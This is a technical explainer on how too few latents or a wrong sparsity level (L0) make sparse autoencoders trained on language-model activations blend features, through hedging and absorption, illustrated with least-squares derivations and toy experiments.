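# Feature hedging and feature mixing in sparse autoencoders with too few latents or the wrong sparsity

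## What a sparse autoencoder is and how its width and sparsity are set

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person could name. Each direction belongs to one hidden unit of the SAE, called a latent. Feature hedging is a fault in which one latent blends several concepts that tend to occur together, or tend to occur apart, because the SAE has too few latents or can activate too few of them at once.

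In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give a hypothetical case in which a latent that should represent French poetry also carries a small negative amount of "Harry Potter", only because text about one is seldom about the other. This makes the latent a slightly noisy detector of French poetry, and using it to steer a model towards French poetry would also steer the model away from Harry Potter. People do steer models with latents. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team stopped a language model from slipping into Chinese in its answer to an English prompt by suppressing a single latent.

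A sparse autoencoder's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. A wrong value of either one produces latents that blend features. This report covers how that happens, how much of it happens in real language models, and whether there is a principled way to choose both values.

### Features as directions

At each layer, a language model computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word). In the models that *Qwen-Scope* covers, this vector has between 2,048 and 5,120 entries.

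SAEs are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a fixed direction in activation space. Such a concept is called a feature. An activation is then roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. In an example from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the sum at the token "Canada" might include directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

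A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs to represent more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model fits them in by letting directions overlap, which does little harm as long as few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number, one adding 1 to it and the other subtracting 1. A decoder that reads a positive value as the first feature and a negative value as the second is wrong only when both are active, because they cancel to zero. If each is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the other, that happens on average once in 400 inputs. But the shared number has no single meaning on its own. An SAE is meant to recover the separate directions.

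Some features may not fit the linear representation hypothesis. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange days and months in circles, which no single direction captures, but they add that correlated one-dimensional features squeezed into one layer could also produce such circles. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso leave non-linear features aside and study failures that occur even when the hypothesis is true, which is the case most favourable to SAEs.

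### From activation to latents and back

For an activation $x$, an SAE computes the latent activations $a$ and then a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that one latent responds to. The function $\sigma$ sets weak or negative responses to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction, and together these columns form the dictionary. The SAE subtracts the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the input to centre the data, then adds it back to the reconstruction. The encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts the point at which each latent begins to fire.

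Training adjusts all of these to lower a loss, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, write in a general form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity, where $\mathcal{S}$ is the measure of activity and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Some designs add the third term to revive "dead" latents, which have stopped firing.

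For example, an SAE for activations with two entries might have three latents, whose directions in both the encoder and decoder are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). In this example, the decoder bias is (0.5, 0.5) and the encoder bias is −0.2 for every latent. Subtracting the decoder bias from the input (3.5, 0.8) gives (3, 0.3). Its dot products with the three encoder directions are 3, 0.3 and −2.04, and adding the encoder bias gives 2.8, 0.1 and −2.24. The simplest choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the latent activations are 2.8, 0.1 and 0. The decoder returns (3.3, 0.6), which is 0.2 below the input in each entry. The squared error is therefore 0.08, with two active latents.

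Much of the literature uses "feature" for both latents and concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rightly distinguish latents from features, since it is uncertain whether a given latent matches a feature.

### How L0 gets its value

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer language model. Their SAE uses a ReLU and an L1 penalty, so $\mathcal{S}$ is the sum of the latent activations. In the toy example that sum is 2.9, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty adds 0.29 to the loss. The L1 penalty controls L0 only indirectly, so whoever trains such an SAE chooses $\lambda$, trains, counts the active latents, and retrains with a higher $\lambda$ if there are too many.

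The L1 penalty also shrinks every activation towards zero, which *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives as one reason to abandon it. If the correct activation of the first latent is 3 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is lowest at 2.95, because raising the activation from 2.95 to 3 would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error.

Gao and colleagues instead use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latent activations on each input and sets the rest to zero. This sets L0 to $k$ without a sparsity penalty. With $k = 1$ in the toy example, only the 2.8 activation remains and the squared error rises from 0.08 to 0.13.

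BatchTopK pools the allowance across a batch of inputs, so that more complex inputs can use more latents. Suppose the batch also holds the input (2.7, 2.6), which gives positive activations of 2.0 and 1.9, and the allowance averages 1.5 latents per input. BatchTopK then keeps the three largest activations across the two inputs. These are 2.8, 2.0 and 1.9, so one comes from the original input and two from the new one. The average allowance need not be a whole number, which is useful for experiments that set L0 slightly above or below the right value. After training, a single threshold for all latents replaces the batch rule, so the SAE can process inputs one at a time.

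JumpReLU gives every latent its own threshold and learns it during training. Activations above the threshold pass unchanged, and the rest become zero. A threshold of 0.5 on each latent in the toy example would have the same effect as TopK with $k = 1$. The penalty here typically falls on the number of active latents, or a smooth stand-in for that number, so L0 again depends on a coefficient. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a way round the trial and error. For Google's open collection of SAEs on the Gemma 3 models, they penalise the squared distance between the number of active latents and a target:

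$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\big(\|a\|_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

Here $\|a\|_0$ is the number of active latents and $L_0^\star$ is the target, which a person still has to choose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that in all of these designs a person decides L0, either by setting it directly or by tuning a coefficient.

### Why width follows compute and L0 stays open

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so researchers usually set an SAE's width by their computing budget instead. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Training compute grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. The team tested different combinations of the two to find which gave the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, then extrapolated from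 the results. As compute increased, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps.

This procedure uses the training loss as a proxy for the quality of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged this and said they had no gold standard to use instead. They also kept the L1 coefficient at 5 throughout, and L0 was below 300 for all three SAEs. Nominal width can also overstate how many latents an SAE uses. About 65 percent of the latents in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million in use.

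Covering more features is a better reason than budget to want a wide dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries to get a latent. Chanin and colleagues think it almost certain that SAEs on language models have fewer latents than there are features, because even the widest still seem to miss some. Neither point determines how wide the dictionary should be. Gao and colleagues, who trained 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, tried the compute-optimal method and called it "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. A wider dictionary has a looser bottleneck, so it reaches a low error more easily regardless of what its latents mean.

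Open releases tend to offer users a choice of a few widths and sparsities, set at round numbers. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* are 16 times as wide as the activation, or 64 times for some models, with $k$ at 50 or 100. McDougall and colleagues provide SAEs with widths from about 16,000 to a million at selected layers, and with target L0s of 10, 50 and 150.

To compare SAE designs, researchers fix a width, train SAEs at several values of L0, and plot reconstruction error against L0. Error falls as more latents become active, so each design traces a downward curve, and the design with the lower curve is judged better. Gao and colleagues compared TopK with other designs in this way at a width of 32,768. On this view, the choice of L0 is a matter of preference, because a small number of active latents is easier for a person to inspect, while a large number reconstructs the activation better. Most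 researchers would expect a very high L0 to make an SAE worse, but all sufficiently low values have been treated as equally valid. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso dispute this assumption, partly because a correct dictionary can rank below a wrong one on such curves.

Gao and colleagues had already noticed that the curve stops being a useful guide to SAE quality at the extreme. An infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by devoting a latent to each, but it would explain nothing.

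Width and L0 often rise together as SAEs grow, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) tested every combination of three widths, from 3,072 to 12,288, and three values of $k$, from 32 to 128. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but lowered a score for sensitivity to rare features by 14.8 percentage points on average. Changing the width moved that score by only about 1.9 points. The dictionaries were small and the finding rests on a single score, but it suggests that the choice of L0 involves more than a tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction.

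### Correlation, hierarchy and what makes a latent right

Hedging depends on how features are correlated. Two features are positively correlated if they are active together more often than expected by chance, and negatively correlated (or anti-correlated) if they are active together less often. Suppose two features are each active on 40 percent of inputs. If they were independent, they would both be active on 16 percent. Their correlation is 0.4 if they are both active on 25.6 percent, and about −0.67 if they are never active together. Negative correlations are much weaker between rare features. Two concepts that each appear on one token in a thousand and never appear together have a correlation of only about −0.001. The trace of Harry Potter in the French poetry latent might therefore well be faint, and the larger worry is a latent that collects many such traces.

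Hierarchy is a stricter relation, in which a child feature is active only when its parent is. For example, "Detroit" implies "city in the USA", but other US cities activate the parent without the child.

Hierarchies also cause a separate fault, feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific one does, because this leaves fewer latents active. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent for cities in the USA that does not fire on New York and Detroit, where latents for those cities fire instead.

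Synthetic data lets experimenters check whether a latent is correct, because they know the true features. They choose the feature directions, decide how often each feature is active, and add the directions of the active features together to make artificial activations. For example, five features that are each active on 40 percent of inputs give a true L0 of 2. Experimenters can also build a ground-truth SAE by hand if they copy the feature directions into the encoder and decoder and set the biases to zero. If the features are perpendicular, a latent is correct when its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 1 with one feature and 0 with all the others.

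With a language model there is no such list to check against, so researchers use indirect tests. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text that activated a latent fitted its description. They also altered latents to see whether the studied model's behaviour changed to match. Sparse probing measures how well one or a few latents can classify text that people have labelled for some concept. None of these tests is sure to catch a slight blend, because the passages that most strongly activate the French poetry latent could all still be French poetry. Some tests are weaker still. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points, yet which scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

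Shi and colleagues also point out that a language model may itself have merged two correlated concepts into one direction. A latent that reproduces this direction would describe the model correctly, even though it wouldn't match the concepts that people would name. A blended latent is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in an SAE trained on a language model than in one trained on synthetic data, where the experimenter knows that the features were separate.

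Two papers from 2025 began the study of hedging as a problem in its own right. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, May 2025) named the effect and studied SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, August 2025; published at ICML 2026) studied L0, including in SAEs that have a latent for every feature but the wrong number of latents active. Both papers attribute the problem to the reconstruction error, which a blended latent can reduce.

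## What one latent learns when two features compete for it

The smallest case in which a blended latent lowers the reconstruction error has two features and one latent. Chanin and colleagues use two perpendicular directions of length 1, $f_1$ and $f_2$, in a space of 50 dimensions. Each feature is either absent or present with strength 1, so an activation can only be 0, $f_1$, $f_2$ or $f_1 + f_2$. By default, $f_1$ is active on 25 percent of inputs and $f_2$ on 20 percent. Ideally the latent would represent one feature and ignore the other. Representing $f_1$ removes more error because $f_1$ is more common, so the remaining question is how much of $f_2$ the latent also picks up.

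Without training a model, we can calculate what one latent learns when two features compete for it. The short derivation is original to this report and uses only least squares, which means choosing the values that minimize the average squared error.

### A latent that fires exactly when one feature is active

Suppose that the latent fires with strength 1 whenever $f_1$ is active and is silent otherwise. When it is silent, the SAE returns only its decoder bias $b$. When it fires, the SAE returns $b + d$, where $d$ is the latent's decoder direction. The SAE then has just two possible outputs, and the error is lowest when each output equals the average of the inputs it stands for. Inputs without $f_1$ average $P(f_2 \mid \neg f_1)\, f_2$, where $P(f_2 \mid \neg f_1)$ is the probability that $f_2$ is active when $f_1$ is not. Inputs with $f_1$ average $f_1 + P(f_2 \mid f_1)\, f_2$. Subtracting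 the first average from the second gives the decoder direction:

$$b = P(f_2 \mid \neg f_1)\, f_2, \qquad d = f_1 + \big[P(f_2 \mid f_1) - P(f_2 \mid \neg f_1)\big]\, f_2$$

The amount of $f_2$ in the latent is how often $f_2$ occurs when $f_1$ is present minus how often $f_2$ occurs when $f_1$ is absent. This difference is zero only if the features are independent, and otherwise it has the same sign as their correlation. The table applies the formula to the four cases for which Chanin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders.

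| Relation | $f_2$ active when $f_1$ is | $f_2$ active when $f_1$ is not | Best decoder bias | Best decoder direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | $0.2 f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Hierarchical ($f_2$ is the child) | 20% | 0% | 0 | $f_1 + 0.2 f_2$ |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | $0.1 f_2$ | $f_1 + 0.1 f_2$ |
| Anti-correlated | 10% | 20% | $0.2 f_2$ | $f_1 - 0.1 f_2$ |

In the hierarchical case, a latent that represents only $f_1$ has no error when $f_1$ is active alone and a squared error of 1 on the 5 percent of inputs where $f_2$ is also active, so its average squared error is 0.05. Adding 0.2 of $f_2$ to the latent creates a squared error of 0.04 on the 20 percent of inputs where $f_1$ is alone, but reduces the squared error from 1 to 0.64 where both are active. The average falls to 0.04. Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight, so adding a small error on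 many inputs can lower the average if it reduces a large error on a few.

The sign of the blend depends on the decoder bias. Without a bias, the SAE's output on inputs with $f_1$ would be $d$ alone, and the best $d$ would be $f_1 + P(f_2 \mid f_1)\, f_2$. The latent would contain a positive amount of $f_2$ in all four cases, even the independent one. With a bias, the latent only has to correct the amount of $f_2$ that the bias supplies. In the anti-correlated case, the bias adds 0.2 of $f_2$ to every reconstruction, but $f_2$ occurs only 10 percent of the time when $f_1$ is active, so the latent subtracts 0.1.

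If the feature directions are perpendicular, the same formula applies separately to every further feature that has no latent. For two rare concepts that never appear together, like French poetry and Harry Potter in the earlier example, the component of one in the other's latent is as small as their correlation. A parent's latent contains much larger components of its children. If a parent always comes with exactly one of five equally common children, none of which has a latent, the parent's latent contains 0.2 of each child, and these components together are 45 percent as long as the parent's own. With a hundred such children, they are only 10 percent as long, so a few frequent children distort the latent more than many rare ones do.

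### An encoder that responds to both features

A real encoder can also respond to $f_2$, which makes the latent activate more strongly when both features are active and improves the fit. Chanin and colleagues study this with a tied SAE, whose latent uses the same unit vector $d$ to encode and decode. Their features here are hierarchical. The parent $f_1$ occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and with its child $f_2$ on another 10 percent. The remaining inputs contain neither.

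With both biases at zero, the latent's activation is $x \cdot d$ and the reconstruction is $(x \cdot d)\,d$. By Pythagoras, the squared error is $\|x\|^2 - (x \cdot d)^2$. Its average over all inputs is

$$\mathcal{L}(d) = \mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - d^\top M d, \qquad M = 0.3\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

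Here $M$ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, written in terms of $f_1$ and $f_2$. The first term of the loss is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.5$ for every direction, so the loss is lowest for the direction $d$ that maximises $d^\top M d$. This is the top eigenvector of $M$, the direction that the matrix stretches most without turning it. The eigenvalues are $(0.5 \pm \sqrt{0.13})/2$, or about 0.430 and 0.070, and the top eigenvector points along $f_1 + 0.303 f_2$. As a check, multiplying $M$ by $(1, 0.303)$ gives $(0.430, 0.130)$, which is 0.430 times the original vector.

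The best latent thus has a loss of $0.5 - 0.430 = 0.070$, compared with $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.100$ for a pure $f_1$ latent. Blending raises the squared error from 0 to 0.084 when the parent is alone and lowers it from 1 to 0.445 when the child is present. The loss curves that Chanin and colleagues plotted likewise have their only minimum between $f_1$ and the even mixture $f_1 + f_2$.

The size of the blend depends on a single number. If the parent occurs alone $k$ times for each time it occurs with the child, the ratio $r$ of $f_2$ to $f_1$ in the best latent satisfies

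$$r^2 + k r - 1 = 0$$

For $k = 3$ this gives 0.303 again. For large $k$ the ratio is close to $1/k$, so it becomes small for a rare child but reaches zero only if the child never occurs. When both features are active on 30 percent of inputs and the parent is alone on 10 percent, $r$ is 0.85 and the latent merges the two almost evenly. In an earlier post on the same work, Chanin and colleagues give a quadratic for the parent's share of the mixture, and its solution matches the eigenvector.

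That post also tests whether squaring the error causes the mixing, by comparing the squared error with the plain length of the error. In its example, the parent appears alone on 35 percent of inputs and with its child on 20 percent. A pure parent latent has an average error length of 0.20, while an even mixture of parent and child has 0.25. The plain length is lowest at the pure parent, but it also has a shallower minimum at the mixture, where training could get stuck. The squared error has only one minimum, at a blend of the two features. When the child accompanies the parent most of the time, both measures are lowest when the latent comes close to merging the two.

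Chanin and colleagues used this to design a training method, "snap loss", which starts with squared error and later switches to the unsquared length of the error. It removed the hedging from their single-latent SAEs, which supports their account of the cause. On SAEs trained on a language model, it did not noticeably change the curve of reconstruction against L0 or the benchmark scores. They concluded that hedging in real SAEs is either too severe for the method to fix or too slight for the benchmarks to detect.

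### What the trained SAEs learned

When the two features were independent, training gave the result that least squares predicts. The latent matched $f_1$, with no $f_2$ in its encoder or decoder, but the decoder bias contained $f_2$ with a size of 0.2. The bias should have been zero because the true data had no constant offset. Chanin and colleagues liken the bias to a latent that is always on, which in effect makes every feature a child of the bias. The bias then includes the average of any feature that has no latent of its own.

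If that is right, the bias of an SAE on a language model should shrink as the SAE gains latents. Chanin and colleagues tested this in their post by growing an SAE on Google's Gemma-2-2b from 64 latents to 131,000. The bias shrank at first but grew again beyond roughly 2,000 to 4,000 latents. Among the SAEs Google had released for the same layer, which had 16,000 to a million latents, those with more latents generally had a smaller bias. But so did those with a lower L0, which the researchers could not explain. The size of the bias is therefore a poor measure of hedging outside toy models.

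In the hierarchical experiment, the child was active on 20 percent of the inputs that contained the parent. The trained latent contained about a quarter as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$, in both the encoder and the decoder. The formula for a latent of fixed strength predicts a ratio of 0.2. The eigenvector calculation, which lets the latent activate more strongly when both features are present, predicts 0.236, and also allowing a decoder bias raises the prediction to 0.25.

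With positively correlated features and a weak L1 penalty (a coefficient of 0.001), the latent again included some of $f_2$, only slightly less than in the hierarchical case. The fixed-strength formula predicts a drop by half, from 0.2 in the hierarchical case to 0.1 here. The difference arises because the encoder can vary the latent's strength. Without a penalty, the best latent of this kind contains 0.23 of $f_2$. With anti-correlated features, the latent had a negative component of $f_2$, as the formula predicts.

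Chanin and colleagues repeated the positively correlated and anti-correlated experiments with two latents instead of one. Both SAEs recovered the two features perfectly, even with the weak L1 penalty in the positively correlated case. The data had not changed, so this is good evidence that the missing latent caused the blending. With two latents, the reconstruction error can reach zero without blending, so blending can't reduce it further. Some pairs of blended latents could also reach zero error, but they would need both latents active to represent $f_1$ on its own, and even a small penalty on activity makes that solution worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found mixing in SAEs with enough latents when L0 was too low, so a missing latent is not the only possible cause.

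The post includes a larger experiment with 20 features and five latents. The first five features were independent, and each was active on about 25 percent of inputs. The other 15 were each active on about 10 percent, with random correlations throughout. The five latents mainly matched the five frequent features, but each had components of the other features mixed into its encoder and decoder. These components became much larger when the frequency of the other 15 features was raised to 15 percent.

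These calculations describe the minimum of the loss, which training may not reach. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data in which some features were nested inside others. None recovered all the features, and none merged the nested ones, although the exact optimum in the two-feature case is known to merge them. Most latents ended up far from any true feature, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect. In the toy results above, however, the trained latents ended up close to the least-squares solution.

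### When a stronger L1 penalty helps

An L1 penalty increases with the latent's activation, so it discourages a blend only if the blend makes the latent more active. With hierarchical features, a blend barely does this, because the child never occurs without the parent, and adding $f_2$ to the encoder therefore does not make the latent fire on any new input. In the tied SAE, the average activation is 0.400 for the pure parent and 0.412 for the best blend. At an L1 coefficient of 0.1, the blend adds 0.0012 to the penalty and reduces reconstruction error by 0.030. Chanin and colleagues found that this penalty did not move the minimum of the loss. In an exact calculation, it raises the ratio of $f_2$ to $f_1$ from 0.303 to 0.306, which very slightly increases the blending.

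The sparsity penalty doesn't help separate anti-correlated features either. A negative component of $f_2$ in the encoder can only weaken the latent's response, so removing it wouldn't lower the penalty.

If the features are positively correlated without a hierarchy, the sparsity penalty can prevent hedging, but only if the correlation is weak enough and the penalty strong enough. This is possible because $f_2$ sometimes occurs alone, as it did on 7.5 percent of inputs in the experiment. A latent that responds to $f_2$ can fire on those inputs too, which would raise its activity from 25 to 32.5 percent of inputs and increase the penalty. Chanin and colleagues report that hedging disappeared when they raised the penalty coefficient from 0.001 to 0.1. They had originally missed this case and added it to their post in April 2025.

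Even then, hedging should not disappear completely under least squares. If the penalty stops the encoder from responding to $f_2$, the latent fires exactly when $f_1$ is active, and the best decoder is still $f_1 + 0.1 f_2$. The penalty depends on how strongly the latent fires and does not favour one decoder direction over another. A component of 0.1 may have been too small to count as hedging in the researchers' plots, or training may have stopped short of the optimum. In either case, the penalty improves the encoder more clearly than the decoder, so a strong penalty is more likely to help someone who uses the latent to detect a concept than someone who uses it to steer.

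### How hedging differs from absorption

Giving the hierarchical pair a second latent removes the hedging but introduces absorption. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. The SAE recovered all four features when they were independent, but when one became the child of another, the parent's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained the child. The child's latent added both directions to the reconstruction instead.

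They also proved that the loss rewards this arrangement. Their proof uses a number $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with $f_1$ as the parent and $f_2$ as the child:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child's latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

When only the parent is present, its latent fires with strength 1 and the reconstruction is exact. When both are present, the parent's latent fires with strength $1 - \delta$ and the child's with strength 1. The decoder then returns $(1-\delta) f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$, so the reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, but the total activation on these inputs falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. In the proof, the child's decoder direction can grow longer than 1, which overstates this reduction for SAEs that fix the length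 of their decoder directions. With that length fixed at 1, absorption still reduces the total activation, but only from 2 to 1.41.

Absorption therefore results from the pressure for sparsity and leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. Hedging lowers the reconstruction error and occurs even when the L1 coefficient is zero. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues also found absorption in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. This makes sense because keeping the parent's latent inactive frees one of the $k$ places for another latent.

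Hedging and absorption also affect the SAE's encoder and decoder differently. Hedging puts the same blend of features into both the encoder and decoder of one latent. Absorption damages the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder, and blends features in the child latent's decoder but not its encoder. This is why Chanin and colleagues examine only decoders when they measure the degree of hedging in language models.

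Absorption can be hard to notice from the decoder alone. In an SAE on Gemma-2-2b, one latent fired on words starting with S, but not on "short", where another latent fired instead. The decoder direction of this "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing this component from the "short" latent also removed most of the latent's effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

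Any correlation between a feature with a latent and one without can cause hedging. Chanin and colleagues list this as a difference from absorption, which is usually said to need a hierarchy. The 2024 experiments by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues suggest that the hierarchy need not be strict. They still found partial absorption, in which the parent's latent fires more weakly when the child is present, when 5 percent of the child's occurrences were without the parent. In the two-latent SAEs that recovered their features perfectly, the features were much less correlated.

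Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" differently, to mean that a parent and its children, such as fruit and its kinds, collapse into one shared direction. That is closer to feature mixing in the sense used here. With a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent, they calculate that the shared direction gives a lower loss than separate latents for $k$ active children once $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, where $\alpha$ is the size of what the shared direction leaves out for each child. The sparsity penalty causes this collapse, so it could happen even in an SAE with spare latents.

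Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption, and narrowing it does the opposite. A wider dictionary has room for more specific latents, and a general latent can fail to fire on inputs where one of them fires. Narrowing the SAE so that the child has no latent of its own ends the absorption, because no other latent can then fire in place of the parent's. But the child still occurs in the data, so its direction moves into the parent's latent, as in the single-latent case. The parent's latent now fires on all the right inputs, but its decoder contains about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. Using it to steer a model towards "city in the USA" would also push the model towards whichever cities lacked latents.

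Matryoshka SAEs contain this tradeoff within a single dictionary, because their first latents must also reconstruct the input without the rest. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) showed in a toy model that parent latents then keep firing when their children are active. But those first latents are in effect a narrow SAE, so they are prone to hedging. Hedging adds a positive amount of the child to the parent's encoder and absorption adds a negative amount, so it may be possible to balance one against the other.

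## What a wrong L0 does when there are enough latents

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to fire at once. The smallest example, which is original to this report, has two features and two latents, and only one latent can fire at a time.

The features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Each occurs alone on 20 percent of inputs, they occur together on 10 percent, and neither occurs on the remaining 50 percent. The SAE has no biases, each latent encodes and decodes with the same unit vector, and only the more active latent fires on any input. If the latents point along $f_1$ and $f_2$, the SAE perfectly reconstructs every input that contains only one feature. When both features are present, it leaves one out, which gives a squared error of 1. The average error over all inputs is therefore 0.100.

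Now suppose that each latent tilts towards the other feature by an angle $t$. The first latent becomes $\cos t\, f_1 + \sin t\, f_2$, and the second is its mirror image. An input with one feature then has an error of $\sin^2 t$. On an input with both, the firing latent has an activation of $\cos t + \sin t$, which leaves an error of $2 - (\cos t + \sin t)^2 = 1 - \sin 2t$. The average error is

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = 0.4\sin^2 t + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2t)$$

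A small enough tilt always lowers this loss, because the loss it adds grows with the square of the angle, while the loss it removes grows in proportion to the angle. If both latents tilt by the same angle, the loss is lowest where $\tan 2t = 0.5$, at about 13 degrees, where it is 0.076. Each latent then contains 0.236 as much of the other feature as of its own. The loss is lower still, at 0.059, if only the first latent tilts, by 22.5 degrees. The first latent then fires on every input that has both features, and the second stays correct.

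These two features are almost independent. Each is active on 30 percent of inputs, so they would both be active on 9 percent by chance. Without a decoder bias, any joint activity causes mixing, and the tilt is always towards the other feature. Even if the features were anti-correlated, with each active alone on 25 percent of inputs and both active on 5 percent, the best equal tilt would still be 6 degrees towards the other feature.

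The shortage of slots causes this only because the features always add with the same sign. If each feature were as likely to be negative as positive, and latents could be negative too, half of the joint inputs would lie along $f_1 - f_2$ or its opposite. A tilt would raise the error on those inputs by as much as it lowered it on the others, so the best tilt would be zero. Older work on dictionary learning often assumes random signs like these. *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* (2013) includes an experiment with one slot and signals that combine two directions, each with a random sign and one stronger than the other. In that setting, minimising the squared error can recover the right dictionary if its directions are evenly spread, as perpendicular ones are. But SAE latents are never negative, and neither are the features in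 the toy models that follow.

### A shortage of one slot in ten

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of L0 by training BatchTopK SAEs on synthetic activations. Their smallest model has five perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space, each active on 40 percent of inputs, which gives a true L0 of 2. Feature $f_0$ is positively correlated with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another.

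BatchTopK suits this test because the number of active features varies between inputs. If the five features were independent, 32 percent of inputs would contain more than two of them. Plain TopK with $k = 2$ would activate too few latents on those inputs, even though $k$ equals the true average number of active features.

With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five features perfectly. The researchers then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution, to rule out a bad starting point as the cause of any errors. Training moved the SAE away from that solution. The latents for $f_1$ to $f_4$ each gained a positive component of $f_0$, but no component of one another. When the researchers made $f_0$ negatively correlated with the other four features instead, the same latents gained a negative component of $f_0$.

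In these trained SAEs, mixing depends on the correlation between features. The features $f_1$ and $f_2$ occur together on about 16 percent of inputs, which would be more than enough to cause mixing in the two-feature example, but their latents did not mix them. The two-feature example also cannot produce a negative component.

The trained SAEs have a decoder bias, which is probably part of the reason, but adding a bias to the two-feature example would not remove the tilt. The SAE probably also saves slots by using the latent for $f_0$ less often. To the extent that it does, $f_0$ is a feature without a latent, and the other latents correct the amount of $f_0$ that the bias supplies, as in the single-latent case.

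Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are particularly worried about negative components because so many concepts in language are mutually exclusive. They also note that a blended latent can steer a model towards combinations that never occur, such as a token that stands for a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once. The opposite of a feature's direction may not correspond to any concept. They suspect that this helps explain why steering with SAEs often gives disappointing results, but this is a conjecture because the toy model has no behaviour to steer.

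### Too low and too high are different faults

The larger toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. The most common feature is active on 34.5 percent of inputs and the rarest on 5 percent, with the rest evenly spaced between. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11, but the listed probabilities add up to about 9.9, so the correlated sampling may raise the average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents and an L0 of 5, 11 or 18.

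At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every feature. At 5, every latent contained components of other features, and the latents for the most common features were affected most. At 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct. In general, the further L0 was from 11, the worse the dictionary was.

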